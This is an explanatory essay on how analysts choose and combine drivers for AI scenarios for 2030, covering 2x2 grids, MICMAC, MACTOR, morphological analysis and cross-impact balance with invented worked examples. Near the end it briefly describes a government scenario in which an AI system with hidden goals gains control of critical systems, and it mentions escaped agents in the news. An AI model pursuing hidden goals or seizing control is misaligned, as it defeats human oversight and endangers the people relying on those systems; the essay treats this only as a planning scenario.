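The bank's two axes, both different from the ministry's, are whether AI systems follow their instructions and whether states require audits of developers. These interact because, without independent checks, the bank has no good way to know whether the systems are reliable, so even if they are, it may keep its human approvers.

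The uncertainty scores are the same for both organisations because they describe the world in 2030, not the organisation. Only the impact scores differ, but that is enough to change both axes. A list of "the critical uncertainties of AI" that doesn't name a decision therefore leaves out impact, which depends on the decision.

### Impact on what, uncertainty about what

Many exercises do leave it out. The sample grid in *Driver Mapping* runs from "less important to policy area" to "more important to policy area", and a policy area contains many decisions. The net zero project was more careful, since it named emissions and energy use. But a driver with a large effect on emissions need not be decisive for a minister who is choosing between policies. In the ministry's case, a rise in the world price of chips would make both building and renting more expensive. Participants might well give it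 a high score for impact even if it left the choice between them unchanged. (Numerical tests can separate the two kinds of impact.)

The uncertainty scale is similarly ambiguous. If participants give export licences an 8 for uncertainty, they could mean that they don't know how much a refusal would hurt the data centre, how extreme American policy might become, or which of the two chosen extremes the outcome will be closer to. The slides by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method* use two of these meanings. One slide refers to uncertainty about how a factor will turn out, and another to uncertainty about its impact. Derbyshire and colleagues argue for ranking drivers by how unsure the group is about which extreme the outcome will be closer to. They say a group can't judge the size of the impact until it writes the scenarios,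 because the impact depends on the other drivers. And a group that is unsure how extreme the outcome could be will already have set the extremes further apart.

Derbyshire and his co-authors also think probability is the wrong measure of uncertainty, and they borrow an example about three tennis matches to show why. A spectator, Miss Julie, has watched both players in the first match many times and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, but she knows much less about the second and third than about the first. John Maynard Keynes called what probability leaves out here the *weight* of the evidence, which they interpret as how complete the evidence is. They propose that a group list,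 for each driver, what it knows, what it knows to be missing, and how much room there is for surprises, and then choose the drivers with the largest gaps.

Ranking drivers by gaps in knowledge would change the AI scores. American licensing is unsettled, but there are published rules and known dates for the end of the comment period and the election. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether developers can control systems that do not exist yet. A group that ranked by gaps would probably move control from 7 to the top of the uncertainty column. The proposal is also practical, because participants can debate a list of missing facts more easily than a score of 7. Derbyshire and his co-authors concede that the judgements stay rough, and that no formula can rank one driver against another when it has both more known facts and more room for surprise. They did not test whether groups that rank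 this way choose better drivers.

### Axes that move together

Relations between the United States and China came third, only one point behind the ministry's second axis. Few people could defend a one-point difference on such a scale. If the participants had given US-China relations an 8 for impact instead of a 6, the matrix's axes would have been licences and US-China relations.

These two are related. Suppose that good and bad relations are equally likely, and that the US licenses chips freely with probability 90% if relations are good and 10% if they are bad. Then the probabilities of the four cells are:

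| | Free licensing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Good relations** | 45% | 5% |
| **Bad relations** | 5% | 45% |

Two of the four scenarios now have a combined probability of 10%, and the other two are the good and bad ends of a single scale. If the axes were independent and the two outcomes on each were equally likely, every scenario would have a probability of 25%. Participants score each driver separately, so the scores don't show that the axes are correlated.

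A nearly empty cell can still be worth writing about. The US tightened chip controls just before the friendly Shenzhen summit, a combination that belongs in the top-right cell, and a group that had deleted that cell as unlikely would have been unprepared. For the ministry, though, relations between Washington and Beijing would add little as a second axis even if the cells were equally full, because a refused licence stops the purchase whether relations are good or bad. The gap between open and closed models is a better second axis.

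A single axis can also combine two drivers that may not move together. The net zero project put social cohesion and institutional trust on one axis, but people can be close to their neighbours and distrust their government. Such a society doesn't clearly fit any of the four cells. The project team compared the finished scenarios on a range of variables to check that they differed enough, which is a sensible way to catch overlapping axes.

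Two independent axes can still produce one clearly good scenario and one clearly bad one. In the UN Development Programme's example matrix, the axes are the pace of technological adoption and the level of social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion gives "a thriving, inclusive digital society", while slow adoption with low cohesion gives a divided one without innovation. Readers will naturally treat the first as the goal and the second as a warning, and may pay less attention to the other two. The Government Office for Science tried to avoid this by giving each of its four societies a mix of good and bad features.

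### Familiar drivers and grave ones

A group can only score the drivers it has thought of. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns argue that the standard method produces plausible but unsurprising scenarios, because participants reason forward from causes they already know and from issues in the news. FoAM makes a similar complaint in its practitioner guide *2x2 Uncertainty*, that the technique tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present". Seniority adds to the problem. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, note that junior participants may keep quiet about opinions that senior managers would dislike, and that the basic method does nothing to prevent this. These are experienced practitioners' judgements, not measurements of how people score. They seem plausible for an AI workshop held in late 2026, when chip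 controls and escaped agents are both in the news.

One remedy is to reason backwards. The group imagines an extreme success or failure in meeting the organisation's own objectives, asks what could have caused it, and then tries to make the outcome more extreme. The ministry might imagine its data centre standing idle in 2030. This could be because its licence was refused, but also because the grid operator never connected the site or foreign companies hired the engineers. Electricity supply isn't among the six relationships and might deserve a place.

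Another remedy is to organise disagreement, for example by having one subgroup attack another's scenario. Wright, Cairns and their co-authors cite a 1989 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, who compared two such methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants rated both adversarial methods higher for the quality of the outcome and for questioning assumptions. These self-ratings don't show that the decisions were better.

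A more serious fault is that the ranking can screen out unlikely disasters. In the invented scores, the 2 for chip manufacturers covers only whether developers will keep depending on them, not whether anything will interrupt the supply. Suppose the group thinks a long stoppage in Taiwan has a 5% chance of happening by then. A common measure of the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is its variance, $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.0475 for the stoppage, less than a fifth of the maximum of 0.25, which occurs at even odds. The group therefore sets the stoppage aside with the predictable elements, however much damage it would do, and all four scenarios assume that Taiwan keeps shipping chips.

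Derbyshire and his co-authors claim that ranking drivers by gaps in the evidence makes such omissions less likely. That may be true where there is little evidence, but analysts have studied a possible crisis over Taiwan for decades, so a group might conclude that it knows a good deal about one and rank it low. A simpler answer is to keep grave events off the axes and check every option against those events. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns recommend asking whether an option is flexible, whether it diversifies what the organisation depends on, and whether the organisation can insure against the worst outcomes. For example, building a data centre in stages gives the ministry more flexibility than ordering it all at once.

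### The defence of the grid and faster versions

Specialists in the method have doubts about its simplicity. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) observe that researchers call the matrix the standard approach, but that planners interpret it in significantly different ways, even within the intuitive logics school. They compare the advantages and drawbacks of two interpretations. A matrix with four tidy cells also makes it easy to end an inquiry too early. Derbyshire and his co-authors quote Ramirez and Wilkinson's warning that groups hurry towards solutions to relieve the anxiety of not knowing, and use judgements of plausibility to stop inquiring too soon.

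Koessler and Schuett are harsher in their review for AI companies. They say that scenario analysis gives no guidance on how to choose and combine driving forces, and that the result depends largely on the participants' knowledge. They suggest candidates, such as the open-sourcing of models, technical breakthroughs and the US-China relationship, but offer no way to tell which matters most. Their criticism is slightly too strong for the grid, which does favor uncertain drivers over predictable ones. But it is fair about the scores, because they come from the participants and the procedure cannot correct them.

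Defenders reply that the grid is there to start a conversation among decision-makers. If the minister gives export licences a 3 and the head of procurement gives them a 9, the reason for the difference is more useful than the average of 6. Chermack and colleagues cite research in which scenario planning widened participants' views of what is important and increased trust between them. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* adds that the technique is quick, flexible and suited to diverse groups.

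This is a good defence of the workshop, but it doesn't help a reader who wasn't there. Many AI scenarios reach their users as published documents that show two axes without the argument that produced them. Chermack and his co-authors describe a study by Wade and others of 24 large Australian companies that publish climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or how the scenarios informed strategy. Some had hired consultants to do the work, so their own managers may have learned little from it.

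Recent proposals try to make the method faster and tie it more closely to the decision. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, begin with the "ghost scenario", the unspoken assumptions about the future behind the organisation's current strategy. The team picks a few of these assumptions and builds scenarios that contradict them. Language models help find evidence for and against each assumption and draft the scenarios.

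Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, began the process in January 2025 and had scenarios by March. Its strategy team reduced 15 topics to two assumptions: whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. At the Finnish food company Fazer, managers listed 15 assumptions, and the team had about six draft futures within two months. AI tools cut the time needed to write the stories and make videos by an estimated 40% at Unum and 50% at Fazer, according to the article. Two of its four authors work for these companies, and neither company ran the slower method for comparison.

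Unum finished with two assumptions and four scenarios, one of which was the ghost scenario. The result looks much like the old matrix with the company's existing outlook in one cell, but the team drew the axes from managers' assumptions. An assumption that supports the present plan bears directly on the decision, while a driver with a high general impact score may not. The ministry's ghost scenario might include the belief that foreign companies will always rent it capacity at a reasonable price. That belief is not among the six relationships, and if it is wrong, the case for building becomes much stronger. The drawback of this method is that it searches only what the present strategy takes for granted, so it can miss developments that don't affect that strategy today but may matter to the next one.

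## Tracing which drivers move the others

The grid scores each driver separately, so it leaves out the effects drivers have on one another. Export controls limit how many chips an AI developer can buy, the supply of chips limits how quickly it can automate its own research, and rapid progress in one country alarms the government of another. A group that traces these links can avoid choosing overlapping axes, and may also find that a driver it ranked low affects something that moves everything else.

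The best-known version of *structural analysis*, a French method for tracing such links, came from energy planning. In *Future memories*, Godet (2010) recalls that he joined the French Atomic Energy Commission in 1971 to build forecasting models of the country's energy needs, and soon realised that forecasting was in crisis. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, Duperrin and Godet (1973) proposed a way to rank the elements of a system and tried it on nuclear energy. The method became known as MICMAC, from the French for "cross-impact matrix" and for the multiplication that produces the ranking.

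### Direct influence

Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe the procedure in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*. The group lists up to about 80 variables and writes a glossary so that everyone means the same thing by each. It then draws a square table with a row and a column for every variable. For each cell, the group asks whether the row variable directly influences the column variable, and scores the influence as 0 (none), 1 (weak), 2 (average) or 3 (strong). Seventy variables require 4,830 questions, which take a seminar of two or three days. Usually about a fifth of the cells score above zero.

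Only direct influence counts at this stage. If chips affect adoption only because they speed up research, the cell for chips and adoption stays at zero. The group must also enter zero if two variables move together only because a third acts on both. If two variables seem to influence each other, the group should first look for the more direct influence and keep both only after further analysis.

An invented example has four drivers. Three of them are chip access (how easily developers can get advanced chips), state rivalry (competition between the US and China over AI) and adoption (how widely organisations use AI).

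| Row acts on column | Chip access | Automated AI R&D | State rivalry | Adoption | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip access | – | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Automated AI R&D | 0 | – | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| State rivalry | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | **4** |
| Adoption | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | **1** |
| **Dependence** | **2** | **6** | **2** | **3** | |

Rivalry affects chip access through export controls and R&D through public funding. Adoption weakly affects R&D by bringing in revenue. The sum of a driver's row is its *influence* on the others, and the sum of its column is its *dependence* on them.

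The group then plots each driver's influence against its dependence and divides the chart into four parts around the average. Arcade and his co-authors call a driver *determinant* if it has high influence and low dependence, and a *result* if it has low influence and high dependence. A *relay* is high on both, so changing it has effects that may feed back and strengthen or cancel the change. An *autonomous* driver is low on both, and the group can usually leave it out.

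In the example, both measures average 3.25. Automated AI R&D is a relay driver and state rivalry is a determinant driver. Chip access is classed as autonomous because its influence is just below average, so a group that stopped here might drop it.

### Indirect influence

Chip access acts on only one driver, but that driver moves two others. To include such chains, MICMAC multiplies the matrix by itself. If $M_{ij}$ is the direct influence of driver $i$ on driver $j$, the influence through one intermediate driver is

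$$(M^2)_{ij} = \sum_k M_{ik} M_{kj}.$$

If every score were 0 or 1, this sum would count the two-step paths from $i$ to $j$. With graded scores, it weights each path by the product of the scores on its links. Through R&D, chip access influences rivalry with a weight of 3 × 2 = 6 and adoption with a weight of 3 × 3 = 9, so its second-order influence is 6 + 9 = 15.

| Driver | Direct influence | Direct dependence | Second-order influence | Second-order dependence |
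|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rivalry | 4 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Chip access | 3 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Automated AI R&D | 5 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 5 | 18 |

Chip access has overtaken R&D and now looks like a determinant driver, with high influence and by far the lowest dependence. R&D has fallen to third. Seven of its 11 points come from its effects on itself, because faster research increases rivalry and adoption, which speed up research.

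Real studies produce similar changes of rank. Arcade and his co-authors give an example from a United Nations Development Programme project that used 65 variables to study the future of an African country. When the ranking included indirect as well as direct influence, the quality of state intervention rose from 8th to 2nd, civil society's freedom to express itself rose from 13th to 5th, and the productivity of investment fell from 3rd to 10th.

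A group can go on multiplying to include longer chains. The authors say that the ranking usually becomes stable with paths of four or five steps, and that the MICMAC software therefore stops at the ninth power. In the four-driver example, influence develops like this:

| Driver | $M$ | $M^2$ | $M^3$ | $M^4$ | $M^5$ | $M^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rivalry | 4 | 16 | 52 | 160 | 556 | 1,744 |
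| Automated AI R&D | 5 | 11 | 47 | 137 | 461 | 1,523 |
| Chip access | 3 | 15 | 33 | 141 | 411 | 1,383 |
| Adoption | 1 | 5 | 11 | 47 | 137 | 461 |

Chip access ranks ahead of R&D at the second power of the matrix and, narrowly, at the fourth, but from the fifth power on the order is rivalry, R&D, chip access, adoption. A group that squared the matrix only once would get a misleading ranking, though it would still be right that chip access deserves more attention than its direct score suggests.

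### How far to trust the ranking

Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that users of MICMAC assume without proof that the ranking will settle. In the example, it would never settle if state rivalry had no effect on chip access, because R&D would have the most influence at every odd power and chip access at every even one. In a system without feedback loops, the higher powers would all be zero.

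Settanni and his co-authors also find it unclear in many studies whether the calculation uses the graded scores or just zeros and ones. Arcade and his co-authors think the exact scores matter less than which links exist. That may be reasonable for 70 variables, but it's wrong for four. If every positive score in the example became 1, chip access would tie with adoption at every power of the matrix, because both act only on R&D.

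A related method called DEMATEL avoids the problem of a ranking that never settles. It divides all the scores by the largest row sum, here 5, to give a matrix $A$, and then adds up paths of every length:

$$T = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The division makes long chains count for less than short ones, so the total is finite. Rivalry comes to 2.62, R&D to 2.46, chip access to 2.08 and adoption to 0.69. MICMAC gives the same order from the fifth power on, which suggests the arithmetic is right.

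The ranking can depend on a single score. If one participant persuades the others that rivalry affects R&D only through chips, rivalry's direct score for R&D drops from 2 to 0, and rivalry falls from first place to third, behind R&D and chip access. Reasonable people could disagree about that score, so the group would do well to recalculate the ranking with each disputed score changed before relying on it.

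The matrix also doesn't show whether each influence is positive or negative, or how quickly it acts. Rivalry reduces Chinese developers' access to chips but increases public spending on their research, and MICMAC adds the two together as influence. Arcade and his co-authors report that attempts to include this information never proved very useful, partly because it was hard to get and the models became unmanageable beyond about 20 variables. An AI exercise with ten drivers is well below that limit, so its designers could at least mark each link as positive or negative.

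Arcade and his co-authors say that about 80% of the results of a structural analysis confirm what the group already thought, and they take this as partial validation. That validation is weak because the same people supplied the scores. Their more convincing claim is that most of the value lies in the other 20%, which the group has to explain or reject. If chip access rises in the ranking, for example, participants can follow the arrows and decide whether they believe the chain of influences that raised it.

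### Power and objectives

MICMAC analyses variables, but many of the variables that matter for AI depend on what particular actors want. Godet's group developed a second method, MACTOR, to analyse those actors. It scores how much power each actor has over the others and where each stands on a list of objectives.

Arcade and his co-authors illustrate it with a 1978 study of air transport in the Paris region up to 1990. Their simplified version has six actors: aircraft manufacturers, scheduled airlines, charter airlines, the state, the Paris Airport Authority and local residents' associations. There are five objectives, such as stricter noise standards and keeping the existing allocation of traffic rights. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

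1. For each actor, write down its aims and what it can do to each of the others.
2. Score each actor's position on each objective as +1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral).
3. For each pair of actors, count the objectives on which they agree and those on which they disagree.
4. Repeat the count with positions scored from −4 to +4, so that objectives an actor cares about weigh more.
5. Score each actor's direct power over each of the others from 0 to 4, and calculate its indirect power.
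6. Weight the positions by power, and turn possible changes in the balance of power into questions for the scenarios.

The scheduled and charter airlines both wanted to influence the design of new aircraft and avoid stricter noise standards, but they opposed each other over traffic rights and organised tours.

MACTOR handles indirect power differently from MICMAC. If $P_{ij}$ is the direct power of actor $i$ over actor $j$, the total is

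$$P_{ij} + \sum_k \min(P_{ik}, P_{kj}),$$

so a chain is only as strong as its weaker link. Suppose a Chinese developer has no direct power over the US government, a power of 2 over Nvidia, which wants its custom, and Nvidia has a power of 3 over the government. The developer's indirect power over the government is then 2. Multiplication would have given 6, more than either link.

In the airport study, the residents' associations came second for total influence because they could put pressure on the state, the most powerful actor. With power adjusted for dependence and scaled to an average of 1, the state scored 1.38 and the charter airlines, the weakest actor, scored 0.45. The study concluded that the airport authority should not ally itself too openly with the charter airlines, and it cites a trade magazine's description of those companies in December 1989 as being on their last legs. This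 is weak evidence that the method can forecast, because the analysis was done in retrospect, from 1990, with a table of actors redrawn from memory. The paper also says that more recent studies are nearly all confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the method is usually this accurate.

For AI scenarios, the most useful part of MACTOR may be the early step of deciding who the actors are. Arcade and his co-authors warn that a state has several parts with different objectives, and they recommend 10 to 20 actors as a workable number. Such a list could separate the US Commerce Department from the Treasury, which have disagreed about chip controls. It might then lead to the question "Which agency will control licences?" This driver is framed as a relationship between actors, and a list of factors such as "chip access" would miss it.

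### From 25 parameters to nine

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had to make a similar choice for the AI scenarios it published in 2025. It relied on discussion within its team instead of a matrix. The team first drew up 25 parameters according to *decision relevance*, meaning how far a change in the parameter would alter strategic decisions, such as where to direct billions of dollars of AI investment or which safety research to prioritise. It then cut the list to nine according to *causal independence*. A parameter should be neither too far upstream, acting mainly through other parameters, nor too far downstream, following mainly from them. Each of the nine can be true or false:

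| Core parameter | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can speed up the whole AI R&D process at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on a catastrophic scale |
| Scalable alignment | A known method ensures that AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can't judge their work |
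| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all the others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ operations |
| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched large projects to win a decisive strategic advantage |
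| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced development |

The Centre classified ten parameters as upstream. It dropped chip supply because shortages matter mainly by making automated AI R&D less likely. It treated a Chinese move against Taiwan as a possible cause of economic crisis, slower growth in compute and a US-China arms race. Poor information security at AI companies could let thieves leak a model or help China catch up, so the Centre expected it to matter through its effects on open-weight models and the gap between developers. The other upstream parameters included a public backlash, a global economic crisis and a shortage of training data.

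It rejected three parameters as downstream. The uptake of AI would depend on capability, alignment and competition between developers. Job loss would depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, which the Centre thought automated AI R&D partly captured. The third was whether AI gives one side a decisive strategic advantage, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence. (The published lists account for 22 of the 25 parameters.)

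There was a good practical reason to be strict, since adding the ten upstream parameters would have raised the number of combinations from 512 to 524,288. But the Red Team Analysis Society warns in *Revisiting influence analysis* that reducing the number of variables may reintroduce biases or simplify a model until it becomes useless.

The nine parameters are not very independent of one another. According to the Centre, open-weight models make misuse more likely, and misuse affects the chance of an arms race or a treaty. When the team combined the parameters, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI R&D as unrealistic. A matrix for nine parameters has only 72 cells to fill, so the team could have checked for such links before settling the list. Some dependence was probably unavoidable, and the Centre aimed only to make the parameters as independent as possible.

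### When to keep an upstream driver

The Centre's filter removes upstream drivers, whereas structural analysis prioritises drivers with high influence and low dependence, most of which are upstream. In the four-driver example, both would keep state rivalry as a driver to vary and discard adoption. The Centre would drop chip access because it acts only through R&D, but structural analysis would keep it because of its downstream effects.

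Some of this conflict comes from a difference in purpose. Godet's method is used to find causes and places where an organisation can intervene, but a powerful cause isn't necessarily a good thing to vary across scenarios. Developers' dependence on ASML, for example, has great influence but is close to a predetermined element. Arcade and his co-authors allow for this by extrapolating the essential variables that follow a predictable course and building scenarios on those that are sensitive to what actors do. A cause that the organisation itself controls counts as a decision rather than a driver.

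In the remaining cases, the choice depends on whether the organisation needs to know why something happened. If the upstream driver makes no difference to the best choice once the outcomes of all the others are fixed, it isn't decisive. The designers can then drop it and vary the driver it moves, and the Centre's rule is better. A bank deciding how far to trust AI agents needs to know what they can do in 2030, and it hardly matters whether a shortage of chips or of training data held them back. The Centre for Future Generations notes on its background page that progress could stall because of limits on compute, data, algorithms, capital or system design. One driver for the pace of progress covers all these causes and any that the group has failed to list.

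The rule fails when two causes of the same outcome call for different responses. Suppose anyone can download a very capable model. If its developer published it, a government might consider restricting publication. If thieves stole it, that restriction would not have helped, and the government should have required the company to improve its security. The parameter "powerful open-weight models" is true in both cases, so a security agency that dropped information security because it is upstream could no longer distinguish publication from theft, which is the distinction it most needs.

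Chip access should also be listed as a separate driver if it affects the decision directly. A ministry with a new public data centre can't fill it without chips, whatever happens to automated research. For this ministry, chip access affects R&D but also directly affects its own choice. The Centre was writing for policymakers in general, and no single list could reflect how directly each driver affects each of their decisions.

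An upstream driver is also worth keeping when it moves several of the chosen ones. Suppose that ample and scarce chips are equally likely, and that R&D and adoption each have an 80% chance of moving fast if chips are ample and a 20% chance if they are scarce. If nothing else links them, R&D and adoption will both be fast or both be slow 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. A group that has dropped chip supply will see the two moving together without knowing why, and may treat fast R&D with slow adoption as just as likely as any other combination.

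Upstream drivers that designers exclude from a scenario framework tend to return in the stories. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its finished scenarios by the pace of progress and the number of leading developers, but in one of them, "Big AI", access to computing power becomes the main limit on capability. In the "Hot War" ending, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of compute. These details make the scenarios more believable. But the invasion happens as part of an arms race, so a reader can't see what it would do in a world where AI progress had already stalled. A chip buyer might need that comparison more than another version of the arms race.

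The same issue arises in reverse with downstream drivers. The Centre dropped job loss, but in 2026 the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate driver. It did so after peer reviewers commented on the earlier set, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. Two of its scenarios have the same capability trajectory, but in "Augmented Growth" labour markets adapt and many new roles appear, while in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces workers on a large scale. If both are plausible, capability doesn't determine how many workers are displaced, and an employment ministry would be right to vary displacement separately.

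The British team chose a third option for compute. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023), constraints on development shared a critical uncertainty with ownership and access. The 2026 update moved those constraints into capability because of their "more direct correlation". The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has a similar arrangement. Its four scenarios differ in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it discusses uncertainty about the inputs to AI separately.

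Treating compute as part of capability leaves room for another driver and keeps the cause visible in the text. But a correlation between two drivers is a reason to combine them only if nobody needs to tell them apart. A low score for capability could mean that chips are scarce or that better algorithms have not appeared. A public data centre would be more valuable to a country that had bought its chips early if chips became scarce, but if algorithms stalled and chips were plentiful, the country could rent capacity cheaply. A ministry using the British scenarios to decide whether to build a data centre would need to write two versions of the slow scenario.

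## Combining drivers into consistent scenarios

Many combinations of drivers' outcomes contradict themselves and can't be used as scenarios. For example, if only one company can afford to train frontier models, there can't also be several rivals whose models are within weeks of each other in capability. Designers use *morphological analysis* to remove combinations whose outcomes conflict. *Cross-impact balance* is a stricter method that keeps only those whose outcomes reinforce one another.

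### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, pioneered morphological analysis and applied it to jet engines, among other things. As Ritchey (2002) explains in *General Morphological Analysis*, it was a way to investigate all the relationships in a problem that has many dimensions and resists measurement. Analysts have since computerised the method and used it for policy and scenario work. It goes roughly as follows:

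1. Choose the drivers and define each one.
2. List the possible outcomes of each driver.
3. Write the outcomes in columns, one column per driver. Taking one outcome from each column gives one possible future.
4. For every pair of outcomes from different columns, ask whether both can hold at once.
5. Delete every future that contains a rejected pair.
6. Fix one outcome and see which outcomes of the other drivers remain possible.

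The fourth step also tests the concepts, as Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. If two participants disagree about whether a pair can coexist, they may be using the same word for different things.

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, allows three reasons for rejecting a pair of outcomes. They may contradict each other by definition, like a single frontier developer and several close rivals. They may be very unlikely to occur together, like a war over Taiwan and a plentiful supply of chips. Or the group may find the combination unacceptable on normative grounds. Ritchey advises care with normative exclusions and wants them clearly labelled, which is sensible because disliking a future doesn't make it less plausible. He says the checks typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

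The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of futures. With two outcomes for each driver, $n$ drivers have $2n(n-1)$ pairs of outcomes:

| Drivers | Possible futures | Pairs of outcomes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 420 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 1,104 |

Checking pairs takes more questions than checking whole futures when there are five drivers, but less than a third as many when there are nine. The questions are also easier. Few people could say whether a future with nine parts is plausible, but most could give a view on whether a binding treaty is compatible with an arms race. Rejecting one pair removes a quarter of the futures, which is 128 of the 512 that nine drivers produce.

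Checking outcomes in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a developer with a three-month lead pauses for a year, its rivals continue at the same pace, and the developer is still ahead at the end. Any two of these outcomes could happen together, but not all three. With nine drivers, checking every set of three outcomes would take 672 questions, which is more than the number of possible futures, so designers have to check the sets where they suspect a conflict.

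### Cross-impact balance

A future can pass these checks and still be unlikely to last. For instance, fast progress and close international cooperation are compatible, but if fast progress makes governments afraid of falling behind, cooperation will be under constant strain. Cross-impact balance, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed at the University of Stuttgart's research centre ZIRIUS and published in 2006, takes such pressures into account. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical uses, and *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) also covers public health.

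Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that analysts list the drivers and their possible outcomes, then score how strongly each outcome promotes or inhibits every outcome of the other drivers. They can base the scores on published research, expert opinion or their own estimates. The scores usually run from −3 to +3. Unlike the scores in MICMAC, they show which outcome an influence favours.

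Let $C(u, v)$ be the score for the effect of outcome $u$ of one driver on outcome $v$ of another. In a future $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, the total support for outcome $v$ of driver $j$ is

$$\theta_j(v) = \sum_{i \neq j} C(z_i, v).$$

The future is consistent if, for every driver $j$, no other outcome has more support than $z_j$, the one the future contains.

Here is an invented example with four drivers: progress in AI (fast or slow), international cooperation (high or low), methods for controlling AI systems (effective or ineffective) and adoption (wide or limited). Each driver has only two outcomes, so one score covers both. A positive score means support for the outcome at the top of the column, and a negative score means support for its opposite.

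| If this holds | Fast progress | High cooperation | Control works | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Progress is slow | – | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cooperation is high | −1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation is low | +2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Control works | 0 | 0 | – | +2 |
| Control fails | 0 | 0 | – | −3 |
| Adoption is wide or limited | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Take the future with fast progress, low cooperation, failed control and wide adoption. Low cooperation supports fast progress (+2), and fast progress supports low cooperation (−2), so those two hold each other in place. Nothing in the table moves control. But adoption gets +2 from fast progress and −3 from failed control, a total of −1, so limited adoption has more support and the future is inconsistent. Of the 16 possible futures, four pass:

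| Progress | Cooperation | Control | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Low | Works | Wide |
| Fast | Low | Fails | Limited |
| Slow | High | Works | Wide |
| Slow | High | Fails | Limited |

Morphological analysis might well have kept all 16, because no pair is impossible.

The scores seem too rough to justify rejecting a future over a single point, so users of the method often keep near misses. Allowing a miss of one point here adds two futures. One is the future just rejected, with fast progress, failed control and wide adoption. The other has slow progress, high cooperation, working control and limited adoption. The UK government's scenarios include something close to each.

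Another reason to be lenient is that cross-impact balance identifies futures that would stay as they are, but a scenario for 2030 describes a single year, when AI may be in the middle of a change. For example, companies could be widely using unsafe systems in 2030 and abandon them in 2032.

### The UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined expert workshops with morphological analysis to build its first set of scenarios, which it prepared in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 (*AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2024). More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; and the geopolitical context. It gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which it admits was an "unrealistically binary simplification", and this produced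 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other for consistency, which left 13 combinations. The experts voted on these, which helped the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough.

A vote doesn't guarantee a varied set of scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two 2023 scenarios with the most open access scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most controlled access scored 4, 4 and 5. The correlation between access and safety is −0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship. A plausible reason is that users can strip the safeguards from an open model. But a minister could not use these scenarios to explore what happens if a few companies control unsafe systems.

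The 2026 set has six uncertainties (the office split one and reworked others) on five-point scales. That makes 15,625 possible combinations and 375 pairs of scores. The Government Office for Science kept most of the 2023 themes, rewrote the narratives and added a new scenario, Augmented Growth. The scores in the scenario headings are:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
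|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the low end of what the office finds plausible for 2030, so AI is much more capable than it was in early 2026 even in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, progress slows too, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and misuse spreads. In Take-Off, automated AI R&D speeds up progress, and a system with hidden goals of its own gains control of critical systems.

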